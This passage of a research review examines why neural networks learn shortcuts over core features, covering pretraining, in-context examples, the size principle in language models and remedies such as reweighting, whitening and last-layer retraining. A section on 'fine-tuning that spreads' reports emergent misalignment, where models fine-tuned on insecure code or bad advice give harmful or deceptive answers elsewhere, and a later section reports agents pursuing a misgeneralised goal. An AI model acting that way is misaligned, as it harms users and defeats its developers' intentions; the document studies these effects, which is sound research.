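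They first tested a small recurrent network, with no pretraining, on lists of ten numbers. The shortcut, whether the list contained a 2, took about 400 bits to learn.

| Core feature | Bits needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 290 |
| The first two numbers match | 175,740 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242,200 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397,640 |

When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 examples contradicted the shortcut. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

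But this isn't clear evidence that availability beat support. Someone could send all the labels without any rule in 200,000 bits, so a code length of 397,640 bits means the network was overfitting and had found almost nothing useful. Even with half the examples contradicting the shortcut, a rule based on the number 2 would leave only about 138,000 bits unexplained, so the description-length account favors keeping it.

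The tests on pretrained models are more informative, because BERT and a similar model called T5 could learn every core feature when nothing competed with it. Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences for 20 pairs of features and fine-tuned the models, on training sets of 2,000 sentences each, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the shortcut.

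For each pair, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became nearly perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was more extractable relative to the shortcut (rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even if no training example contradicted the shortcut.

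Lovering and colleagues say these correlations don't establish that extractability causes the choice. They suggest making a feature more extractable by first training the model on another task, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in models trained on rewards rather than labelled examples.

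### How much reading it takes to prefer grammar

If pretraining makes features salient, more pretraining should change which features a model prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They pretrained 12 versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion.

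They then fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly the training sentences that contained the word "the". The conflict test used new sentences in which the two features predicted different labels.

When only one feature predicted the label, nearly all the models learned it almost perfectly, although two of the four grammatical features were too hard for models that had read fewer than 100 million words. But when a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label, only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for grammar, and even it often followed the surface feature.

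Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The last column below gives the extra bits needed to encode the labels with a surface rule that is wrong on that share of the sentences.

| Words read in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar took over | Evidence against the surface rule |
|---|---|---|
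| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% | More than 808 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 295 to 808 bits |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 114 to 295 bits |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% | About 0 bits |

In Bayesian terms, pretraining on more text reduced the prior favoring surface rules from more than 800 bits to roughly zero. Longer fine-tuning was no more effective in pilot runs, which a prior also explains better than slow learning does.

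The table averages over very different pairs, though. The models relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case, but rarely on its length. The public RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages that the other versions weren't, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its preference.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model first learns to represent grammatical features during pretraining and only much later learns to prefer them. That would mean a model's preference for a feature is distinct from how easily it can extract the feature. But a model can learn two features to near-perfect accuracy from thousands of examples even if one needs far fewer than the other. Grammatical features may therefore have kept getting easier to learn with more pretraining. Measuring how many bits they take to learn at each amount of pretraining would test this, but Warstadt and colleagues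 measured only accuracy, and Lovering and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining.

The public RoBERTa's preference for grammar was still incomplete. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show which surface features, if any, still attract current models.

### Examples in the prompt

Learning from a prompt doesn't change the weights, so gradient starvation and slow learning can't occur while a model reads the examples. Its preferences among regularities must therefore come from earlier training.

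In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, the texts labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 all negative restaurant reviews. They then asked GPT-3 to label texts such as positive restaurant reviews.

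With reviews, GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. When comparing two sentences or answering a question about a passage, the original model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions favored meaning. Training after pretraining can therefore also change which features are salient. With comments that might be toxic, neither version clearly favored one feature.

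Si and colleagues next tried to steer the models towards the feature they used less. In one condition, the researchers changed eight of the 16 examples so that only the intended feature gave the right label in those eight. The other feature was then right only half the time, no better than guessing. On average, this raised the instruction-trained model's use of the intended feature from 30.5% to only 51.6%.

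Sixteen examples contain very little evidence, so this result may not show a failure to follow it. The labels were about 65,000 (2^16) times more likely under the intended rule. A model that had read many discussions of whether reviews were positive, and hardly any of whether they ended in an exclamation mark, might reasonably start with a prior strong enough to outweigh that.

Explaining each label in words worked better, raising the figure to 64.3%. The effect of replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful labels varied widely with the intended feature. When that feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, these labels raised its use from 28.7% to 95.5%, compared with 66.0% for the eight counterexamples. For sentence length, they lowered its use from 27.3% to 22.8%, while the counterexamples raised it to 40.1%.

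For a Bayesian learner, the eight counterexamples are equally strong evidence for the intended feature, whether that feature is genre or length. Either the model assigned length a lower prior probability or length was harder for it to extract from the prompt. Si and colleagues note that Lovering's measure of extractability is hard to apply to prompts, so their experiments can't separate these explanations. They tested GPT-3 in January 2023, and current models may respond differently to counterexamples.

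### When a network memorises its tasks

For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch and studied how the models' use of context developed during training. Their results therefore concern the mechanism rather than any large language model.

In one of their three tasks, the network is given balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Training uses a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mixture of ball types. The network could memorise the collection and infer which urn the balls came from, or it could estimate the mixture from the balls drawn so far, as if any mixture were possible. Memorising usually gives a lower loss on the training urns, while estimating the mixture works better on new ones.

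Networks often learned the general strategy first and switched to memorising later. Wurgaft and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference between the two strategies:

log odds of memorising = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the loss is for memorising, and *C* is how much more complex memorising is. The complexity of each strategy is estimated by compressing its code and data, then raising the result to a power β. The remaining constants, α and γ, set how quickly evidence builds up.

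If an ideal Bayesian counted every sequence in full, its log odds would grow in proportion to *N*. Here they grow more slowly, because 1 − α is less than 1. If 1 − α were 0.5, doubling *C* would quadruple the time before the network switched. More urns make memorising more complex, and with enough of them the network might not switch within any practical amount of training.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ in each setting, but predicted the networks' answers very accurately throughout training. In a task based on linear regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variation. The fitted complexity penalty was weaker for wider networks, which memorised more readily.

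This is good evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity can describe what networks do over time. The complexity measure relies less on salience than prequential coding does, since the compressed size of a program doesn't depend on how fast a network learns it. But β does depend on the network, because Wurgaft and colleagues fit it to the network's answers. As in Marty and colleagues' experiments, more evidence also meant more training steps, so slow learning could cause a similar delay.

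The formula also treats the two strategies as separate hypotheses competing for probability, so it would miss interactions between them. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that strategies can help each other develop. Networks could solve its task from the context or from memory, and they eventually used a combination of the two.

### Do language models follow the size principle?

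Two studies from 2025 tested language models on the number game, which Tenenbaum originally used to test people. A computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100, such as 2, 16 and 4, and the player judges which other numbers it might produce. These three numbers are all even and all powers of 2. The range contains 50 even numbers and seven powers of 2, counting 1, so the size principle strongly favours the narrower rule.

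In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave this game to five models, including GPT-4o. They also made a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston might suggest "cities in Texas" rather than "cities in the US". They measured how closely each model's answers matched the narrowest rule that fitted the examples, and whether the match improved with more examples.

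When asked a plain question, the models showed no strong evidence of the size principle in either game. Gaps in their knowledge of numbers and cities didn't explain this. When the prompt listed properties of each number, such as "even" or "a power of 2", the models began to favour narrow rules, and GPT-4o's answers became almost the same as people's.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models need access to the possible rules. Salience and specificity would then have separate roles, since a learner can't favour a narrow rule that it hasn't considered. But a model could also succeed by accepting only numbers that have every listed property the examples share, which would select a narrow rule without comparing the sizes of the rules.

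In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. They compared its answers and people's answers with several versions of a Bayesian model. The figures below measure the difference between the answers and the Bayesian model, so a lower figure means a closer fit.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
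|---|---|---|
| Prior and size principle | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Prior but no size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Size principle but no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For o1-mini, removing the size principle made the fit worse, and removing the prior made it better. Without a prior, the size principle always favors the smallest possible set, which for a single example is just that number. The answers from o1-mini tended to follow this pattern. Shown only 15, it accepted little else, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. A model biased toward answering "no" would do the same, so the result is only weak evidence that o1-mini's answers depend on how many numbers a rule covers.

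A model without the size principle fitted people's answers slightly better than one with it. This result is consistent with Endress's complaint that modellers shouldn't take the principle for granted, though it doesn't overturn the evidence from word learning.

The two studies may be compatible. Bazigaran and Sohn also found that GPT-4o answered less systematically than o1-mini, which reasons before it answers and may list possible rules for itself. Both models date from 2024, so neither study shows how current reasoning models play the game.

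### Fine-tuning that spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on tasks very different from the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical or risky financial advice.

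Bad medical advice fits a narrow rule, "give bad answers to medical questions", and a broad one, "give bad answers to everything". This kind of fine-tuning normally scores only the answers, as with an image classifier, and both rules predict those equally well. The size principle would favour the narrow rule if training also scored the questions, since they are all medical. The spread of bad answers to other subjects therefore isn't a failure to follow the evidence, but the model's lean towards the broad rule still needs explaining.

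Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad misalignment with misalignment limited to one task in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the broad form is easier to induce.

Calling the broad form "easier" could support either view. If it needs fewer distinct examples, that suggests a prior for broad rules, while needing fewer training steps suggests faster learning. A smaller change to the weights would be consistent with both. The narrow rule also has an extra condition, so it would take more bits to state, and the model would have to detect medical questions to apply it.

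Li and colleagues question how general the broad form is. They fine-tuned six open models on harmful data and tested them on 822 ordinary user requests. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each request was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. Requests closer to the training data later drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

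The figure probably overstates how predictable individual answers are. The researchers averaged requests in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. Distance also didn't predict the effect of rephrasing a question. For the advice datasets, closer requests tended to be more open-ended, which might itself invite harmful answers, but this wasn't the case for insecure code.

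Li and colleagues found that training on the same harmful content produced about half as much misalignment on average when it was written as code rather than as advice. The content was the same, so its availability seems to matter as well as what it implies. A Bayesian could reply that the format is evidence too, since bad answers that appear only in code give less reason to expect them in conversation.

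On present evidence, the spread involves both salience and a prior. The training data don't settle the choice between narrow and broad, so something like a prior must. What the model learned earlier about which requests are alike seems to shape that prior. The evidence is fairly recent, since the six models include Qwen3.5-27B from 2026, but none of them is among the most capable models now in use.

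Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with putting eight harmful answers in the prompt. After fine-tuning, requests closer to the training data again drew more harmful answers, and the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 across four models. This pattern didn't appear with the examples in the prompt, where the average correlation was +0.43. The prompt examples were answers to general questions rather than insecure code, so the difference in examples could also explain the result. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a model will generalise from a prompt as it does from fine-tuning.

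## What the answer means for shortcut learning

A network that classifies a landbird on water as a waterbird may be using the cue that the data best support. If it would make more errors relying on the bird than on the background, the background is the better guide, and anyone who wants the network to use the bird has to change the data. But if the network can identify birds well and relies on the background because backgrounds are large and easy to extract, the bird is already the better-supported cue. Changing the input, the network's representation or the training procedure may then be enough to make the network use the bird.

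Researchers usually compare remedies by worst-group accuracy. They sort the test pictures into groups, such as the four combinations of bird type and background, and report the accuracy in the group where the network does worst.

### Rebalancing the data and adding counterexamples

A developer can balance the four groups in Waterbirds by discarding pictures from the large groups, drawing pictures from the small ones more often, or multiplying the loss on the small ones. Discarding would leave only 224 of the 4,795 pictures, since the smallest group has 56. Multiplying the loss keeps every picture, but each waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Balancing only the two classes wouldn't help much, because the background would still give the right label for 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds.

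Reweighting adds no new pictures, so a network can still memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. For a linear model that can fit every example, reweighting may make no lasting difference, because it doesn't change the max-margin solution.

Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 86.5% for group DRO and 93.5% for CPT, a 2024 method. Both need a group label for every training picture. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network once and then retrains with extra weight on the examples it got wrong, reaches 86.7% without those labels. On CelebA, where the usual task is to recognise blond hair, JTT reaches only 81.1%, compared with 88.3% for group DRO. All these figures still depend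 on group labels for the validation data, which are needed to select the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy.

Reweighting should fail when the training data contain no conflicting pictures. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives worst-group accuracies for the usual Waterbirds and for a version in which bird and background always match in training:

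| Method | Background right in 95% of training pictures | Background right in 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| CVaR DRO (concentrates on the pictures with the highest loss) | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| LfF (adds weight to pictures that a deliberately biased network finds hard) | 79.1% | 61.5% |

All three methods did much worse without conflicting pictures. Oddly, LfF still beat ordinary training by about 15 points, the same gain as when conflicting pictures were included. Perhaps it gave extra weight to pictures whose backgrounds were hard to recognise. The figure for ordinary training has a spread of 6.9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

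If conflicting pictures are missing, a developer can photograph or generate some. *SAGE* (2026) adds generated images to the training set without using group labels. It reports worst-group accuracy higher than the best earlier method of this kind by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift, another image collection. However, most of the earlier methods' figures come from their original papers, so the training conditions may have differed. Generated pictures help only if the generator can vary the background while keeping the bird recognisable.

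Even when groups are balanced, the examples within a group can share another coincidental feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smallest Waterbirds group. Most of the existing methods it tested then had notably lower worst-group accuracy. A network trained on gulls over land may do well on other gulls there but still fail on pelicans.

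### Making the shortcut less available

When the network already has enough evidence for the bird, a developer can make the background harder to use, for example by removing patches of it or taking out its colour. When Hermann and colleagues did this, their networks relied more on the bird. But someone has to know what the shortcut is and where it appears in the picture.

Whitening is a more general method that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no direction correlates with another. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies whitening to a trained network's internal representation, then fits a linear classifier to the result.

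They explain the effect by rewriting the max-margin problem. Let λ_k be the variance of the data in direction *k*, and *v*_k the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling to a variance of 1. The max-margin classifier minimises

Σ *v*_k² / λ_k

while keeping every margin at 1 or more. If the shortcut's direction has a variance of 25 and the core feature's has 1, the same influence on the output costs 25 times less through the shortcut. Whitening sets every λ_k to 1 and removes the discount. The classifier then also has a reason to avoid margins larger than it needs, which brings it closer to the equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommend.

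Holstege and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial examples similar to those of Puli and colleagues, but with a shortcut only five times the size of the core feature. An ordinary classifier again used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. On test data where the shortcut was right half the time, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples.

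They also derive the limiting weights for larger numbers of noise inputs. With these settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the margin and the shortcut 0.02. The noise typically shifts the output for a new example by 0.1 when there are twice as many noise inputs as examples, but by about 1, as much as the core feature does, when there are 1% more. The shift is larger in this case because whitening magnifies directions in which the training examples hardly varied. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a better estimate of the variances.

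Whitening treats every direction as equally useful, which isn't always true. Earlier work found that it can harm generalisation by removing information about how the data vary. Whitening also can't help a linear classifier use a core feature that the network never extracted.

### Limiting the margin

Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a cure for gradient starvation, changes the loss instead. With labels of +1 and −1, the loss for an example with label *y* and output *f* becomes

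log(1 + exp(−*yf*)) + (λ/2) *f*²

The added term penalises large outputs. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6 when λ is 0.1, and about 0.4 when λ is 1. Once the background has brought a picture to that margin, relying on it further would raise the loss. Puli and colleagues' margin control works in a similar way.

The method should work best when the core feature can give every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues show that a bias can remain when the core feature can't do this. They trained a small ReLU network on four clusters of points, two of them more common than the others. With λ at 1, the boundary learned from the logarithmic loss moved to where squared error puts it, but it still leaned towards the common clusters. Adding the penalty to squared error didn't move the boundary.

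This preference comes from the clusters' frequencies, so removing it requires changing those frequencies or reducing the variance within the clusters. Limiting the margin addresses a different cause.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may represent the core feature and still give it too little weight in its final answer. In last-layer retraining, a developer trains the network normally, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer to data that the network hasn't seen. A version called deep feature reweighting uses equal numbers of examples from each group. Last-layer retraining takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for group robustness.

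Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining sometimes helped even when the new data appeared to be as unbalanced as the old. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated why. Its measurements didn't support the first hypothesis, which was that training clusters the representations of each class around its most common group, and that unseen data let the new layer avoid this.

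The group balance of the held-out data explained the gains much better. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, but much better when the held-out data was more balanced. Once Hill and colleagues controlled for balance and the amount of data, the worst-group accuracies from retraining and ordinary training had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Last-layer retraining is therefore mostly a way to rebalance the evidence after the network has learned its features, and it takes little compute.

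Some versions balance the groups without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γ*p*), apart from a correction for class size, where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. Suppose γ is 4 and *p* is 0.95 for matching pictures and 0.05 for conflicting ones. Each conflicting picture then counts about 37 times as much as a matching one. If conflicting pictures make up 5% of the data, they receive about 66% of the weight. The method uses the original network's mistakes to find conflicting pictures, so mislabelled pictures would also receive large weights.

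Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. In a small experiment, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that they had. It trained a network on coloured digits, froze the earlier layers, and fitted one new last layer to predict the digit class and another to predict the colour. The digit predictor used three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, and the colour predictor used one. The fitting penalty favoured small sets of units, so the other 28 may also have contained useful information, but a few units were enough.

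In Yunis's experiment with joined digits and photographs, by contrast, a decoder could recover little about the photographs after ordinary training. A new last layer could therefore do little to help such a network use the photographs. The network would need retraining with the digits removed, shrunk or made uninformative.

### Smaller batches

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* (May 2026) argues that full-batch descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches in mini-batch descent favours core features.

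In this argument, each training example is a player in a game. An example can push the weights mainly towards using the core feature or mainly towards the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. The push with the higher payoff spreads to other examples, and occasionally an example switches at random. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much the two pushes interfere with each other.

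Suppose the interference is 0.5 and the network starts, as in the paper's simulations, with the shortcut learned to a level of 0.4 and the core feature to 0.02. If every example pushes towards the core feature, each one's payoff is 1.18. If they all push towards the shortcut, it is 0.59, because the shortcut has less loss left to remove. But under full-batch descent, each example's payoff depends on which feature the others push towards. Pushing towards the core feature has the higher payoff only if more than about 57% of the examples do so, and below that share the shortcut takes over.

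With mini-batches, a batch may happen to contain only examples that push the network towards the core feature. These examples have a value of 1.18, compared with 0.59 for examples elsewhere, so the core feature can spread from a small start.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.
- The two kinds of push are perpendicular and equally strong.
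- Training uses squared error and continues indefinitely, while random switches become vanishingly rare.

The assumption of endless training matters a great deal for large batches. If few examples push towards the core feature, a batch of 128 made up only of those examples is too improbable to occur in any real training run. The full-batch result also requires that the shortcut's level isn't too far above the core feature's. If the shortcut's level were 0.8 and the core feature's 0, the 57% threshold would fall to 41%, and the same reasoning would favour the core feature even without mini-batches. That fits Chou and Hoang's finding that a well-learned shortcut can help a network learn the correct rule.

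The experimental support is modest. On coloured digits whose colour was right 90% of the time, full-batch and mini-batch descent both fitted the training set perfectly. Accuracy on new images was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. If every error fell on the tenth of the images whose colour was wrong, the networks would have got 29% and 19% of those wrong. Mini-batch descent takes many more steps in each pass through the data, which could produce the same difference. Shah and colleagues had already varied the batch size in their experiments with banded numbers, and the networks still relied on the easy number.

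The paper also found that adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, and it attributes this to the networks memorising the noise. But a Bayesian learner would also rely more on colour, because noise makes a digit's shape harder to recognise while leaving its overall colour clear.

### When more data helps

Marty and colleagues predict that more data will first move a network from a simple shortcut to the core feature and may later move it to a complex cue that is as unreliable as the shortcut. Adding such a cue to the earlier example, in which the core feature overtook the shortcut at 2,000 examples, illustrates their framework. The cue might be small details that reveal where each picture came from.

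| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Excess bits per label | Range where its total is shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | Up to 2,000 examples |
| Core feature | 500 | 0.10 | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Complex unreliable cue | 2,500 | 0 | Above 20,000 |

A developer with 1,000 pictures should collect more, but one with 15,000 should be careful, because another 10,000 from the same sources could make the network perform worse in new places while improving its score on an i.i.d. test. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training set can therefore act as regularisation.

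This works only if the core feature is the best choice over some range of dataset sizes. If the complex cue took 600 bits to describe instead of 2,500, the network would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex cue at about 1,670 examples. No amount of data of the same kind would then make the core feature the best choice.

More varied data help in a different way, by making the shortcut less predictive. If new backgrounds raised the shortcut's excess to 0.50 bits per label, the core feature would overtake it at 1,000 examples. Pretraining could have a similar effect by reducing the number of bits needed to learn the core feature. If that number fell to 200, the core feature would overtake the original shortcut at 500 examples. But pretraining might also reduce the number of bits needed to learn the shortcut.

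These figures are only illustrative. For a real dataset, the upper limit is usually unknown, so breaking the link between the cue and the label is safer than trying to stop collecting data at the right moment.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Agents trained by reward can learn shortcuts too. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still handled the obstacles well, but it used that skill to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

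"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward in training, so salience didn't override better support when the agent chose the second. Direction may have been easier to learn than the appearance of a small coin, but an ideal Bayesian could also have chosen it. The appropriate remedy is to change the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of them made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

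Counterexamples can be less effective for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent's behaviour partly determines what it learns from. A classifier is given the label with each picture of a landbird on water, but an agent in a level with a displaced coin can learn where the reward is only if it sometimes reaches the coin.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside an agent with a similar problem. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, and it often went towards that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They identified eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the agent by altering them. The network represented the intended goal, but the agent didn't reliably pursue it. Last-layer retraining helps classifiers in the same situation, where the network represents the intended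 feature but doesn't reliably use it. Both agents were small networks trained on simple games, so they don't show how often larger agents have this problem.

### How to find the cause

A developer choosing a remedy for a new dataset can start by measuring how well each feature predicts the label. Lim and colleagues do this by multiplying each example's correct label by the label the feature would give, both coded as +1 or −1, and averaging the products. The result equals twice the predictivity minus 1, so in Waterbirds it is 1 for the bird and 0.9 for the background.

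Availability needs a separate measurement. The developer can train one network on pictures in which only the bird predicts the label, and another on pictures in which only the background does. Each network's accuracy and the number of examples it needs show how easily it learns that feature alone. Alignment with the neural tangent kernel is quicker to calculate, but Lim and colleagues warn that it can miss a shortcut if a stronger one already dominates the correct label.

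If the network identifies 98% of birds correctly without using the background, and the two kinds of error are independent, it should usually follow the bird in a conflict test, where bird and background disagree, because the background is right only 95% of the time. A network that relies on the background more than these accuracies justify has a bias that the data don't explain.

The developer should then retrain with more distinct pictures but the same number of steps, and separately with more steps on the same pictures. A decoder trained on the finished network can show whether it represents the bird at all. The results suggest what to try first:

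| Result | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Bird and background never conflict in training | Collect or generate conflicting pictures |
| The network identifies birds less reliably than the background predicts the label | Add more varied or clearer pictures of birds, and balance the groups |
| More distinct pictures reduce the bias, but more steps don't | Add conflicting pictures that are too varied to memorise cheaply |
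| More steps reduce the bias | Train for longer, or make the background less available |
| The bias remains, but a decoder can identify the bird | Retrain the last layer on balanced data, or whiten the representation first |
| The bias remains, and a decoder can't identify the bird | Shrink or mask the background and retrain the whole network |

Several causes can operate at once, so more than one row may apply. After each change, the developer should repeat the conflict test with species and backgrounds that were not used to choose the remedy. Otherwise the network may pass because it has learned a new shortcut that also works on the old test pictures.
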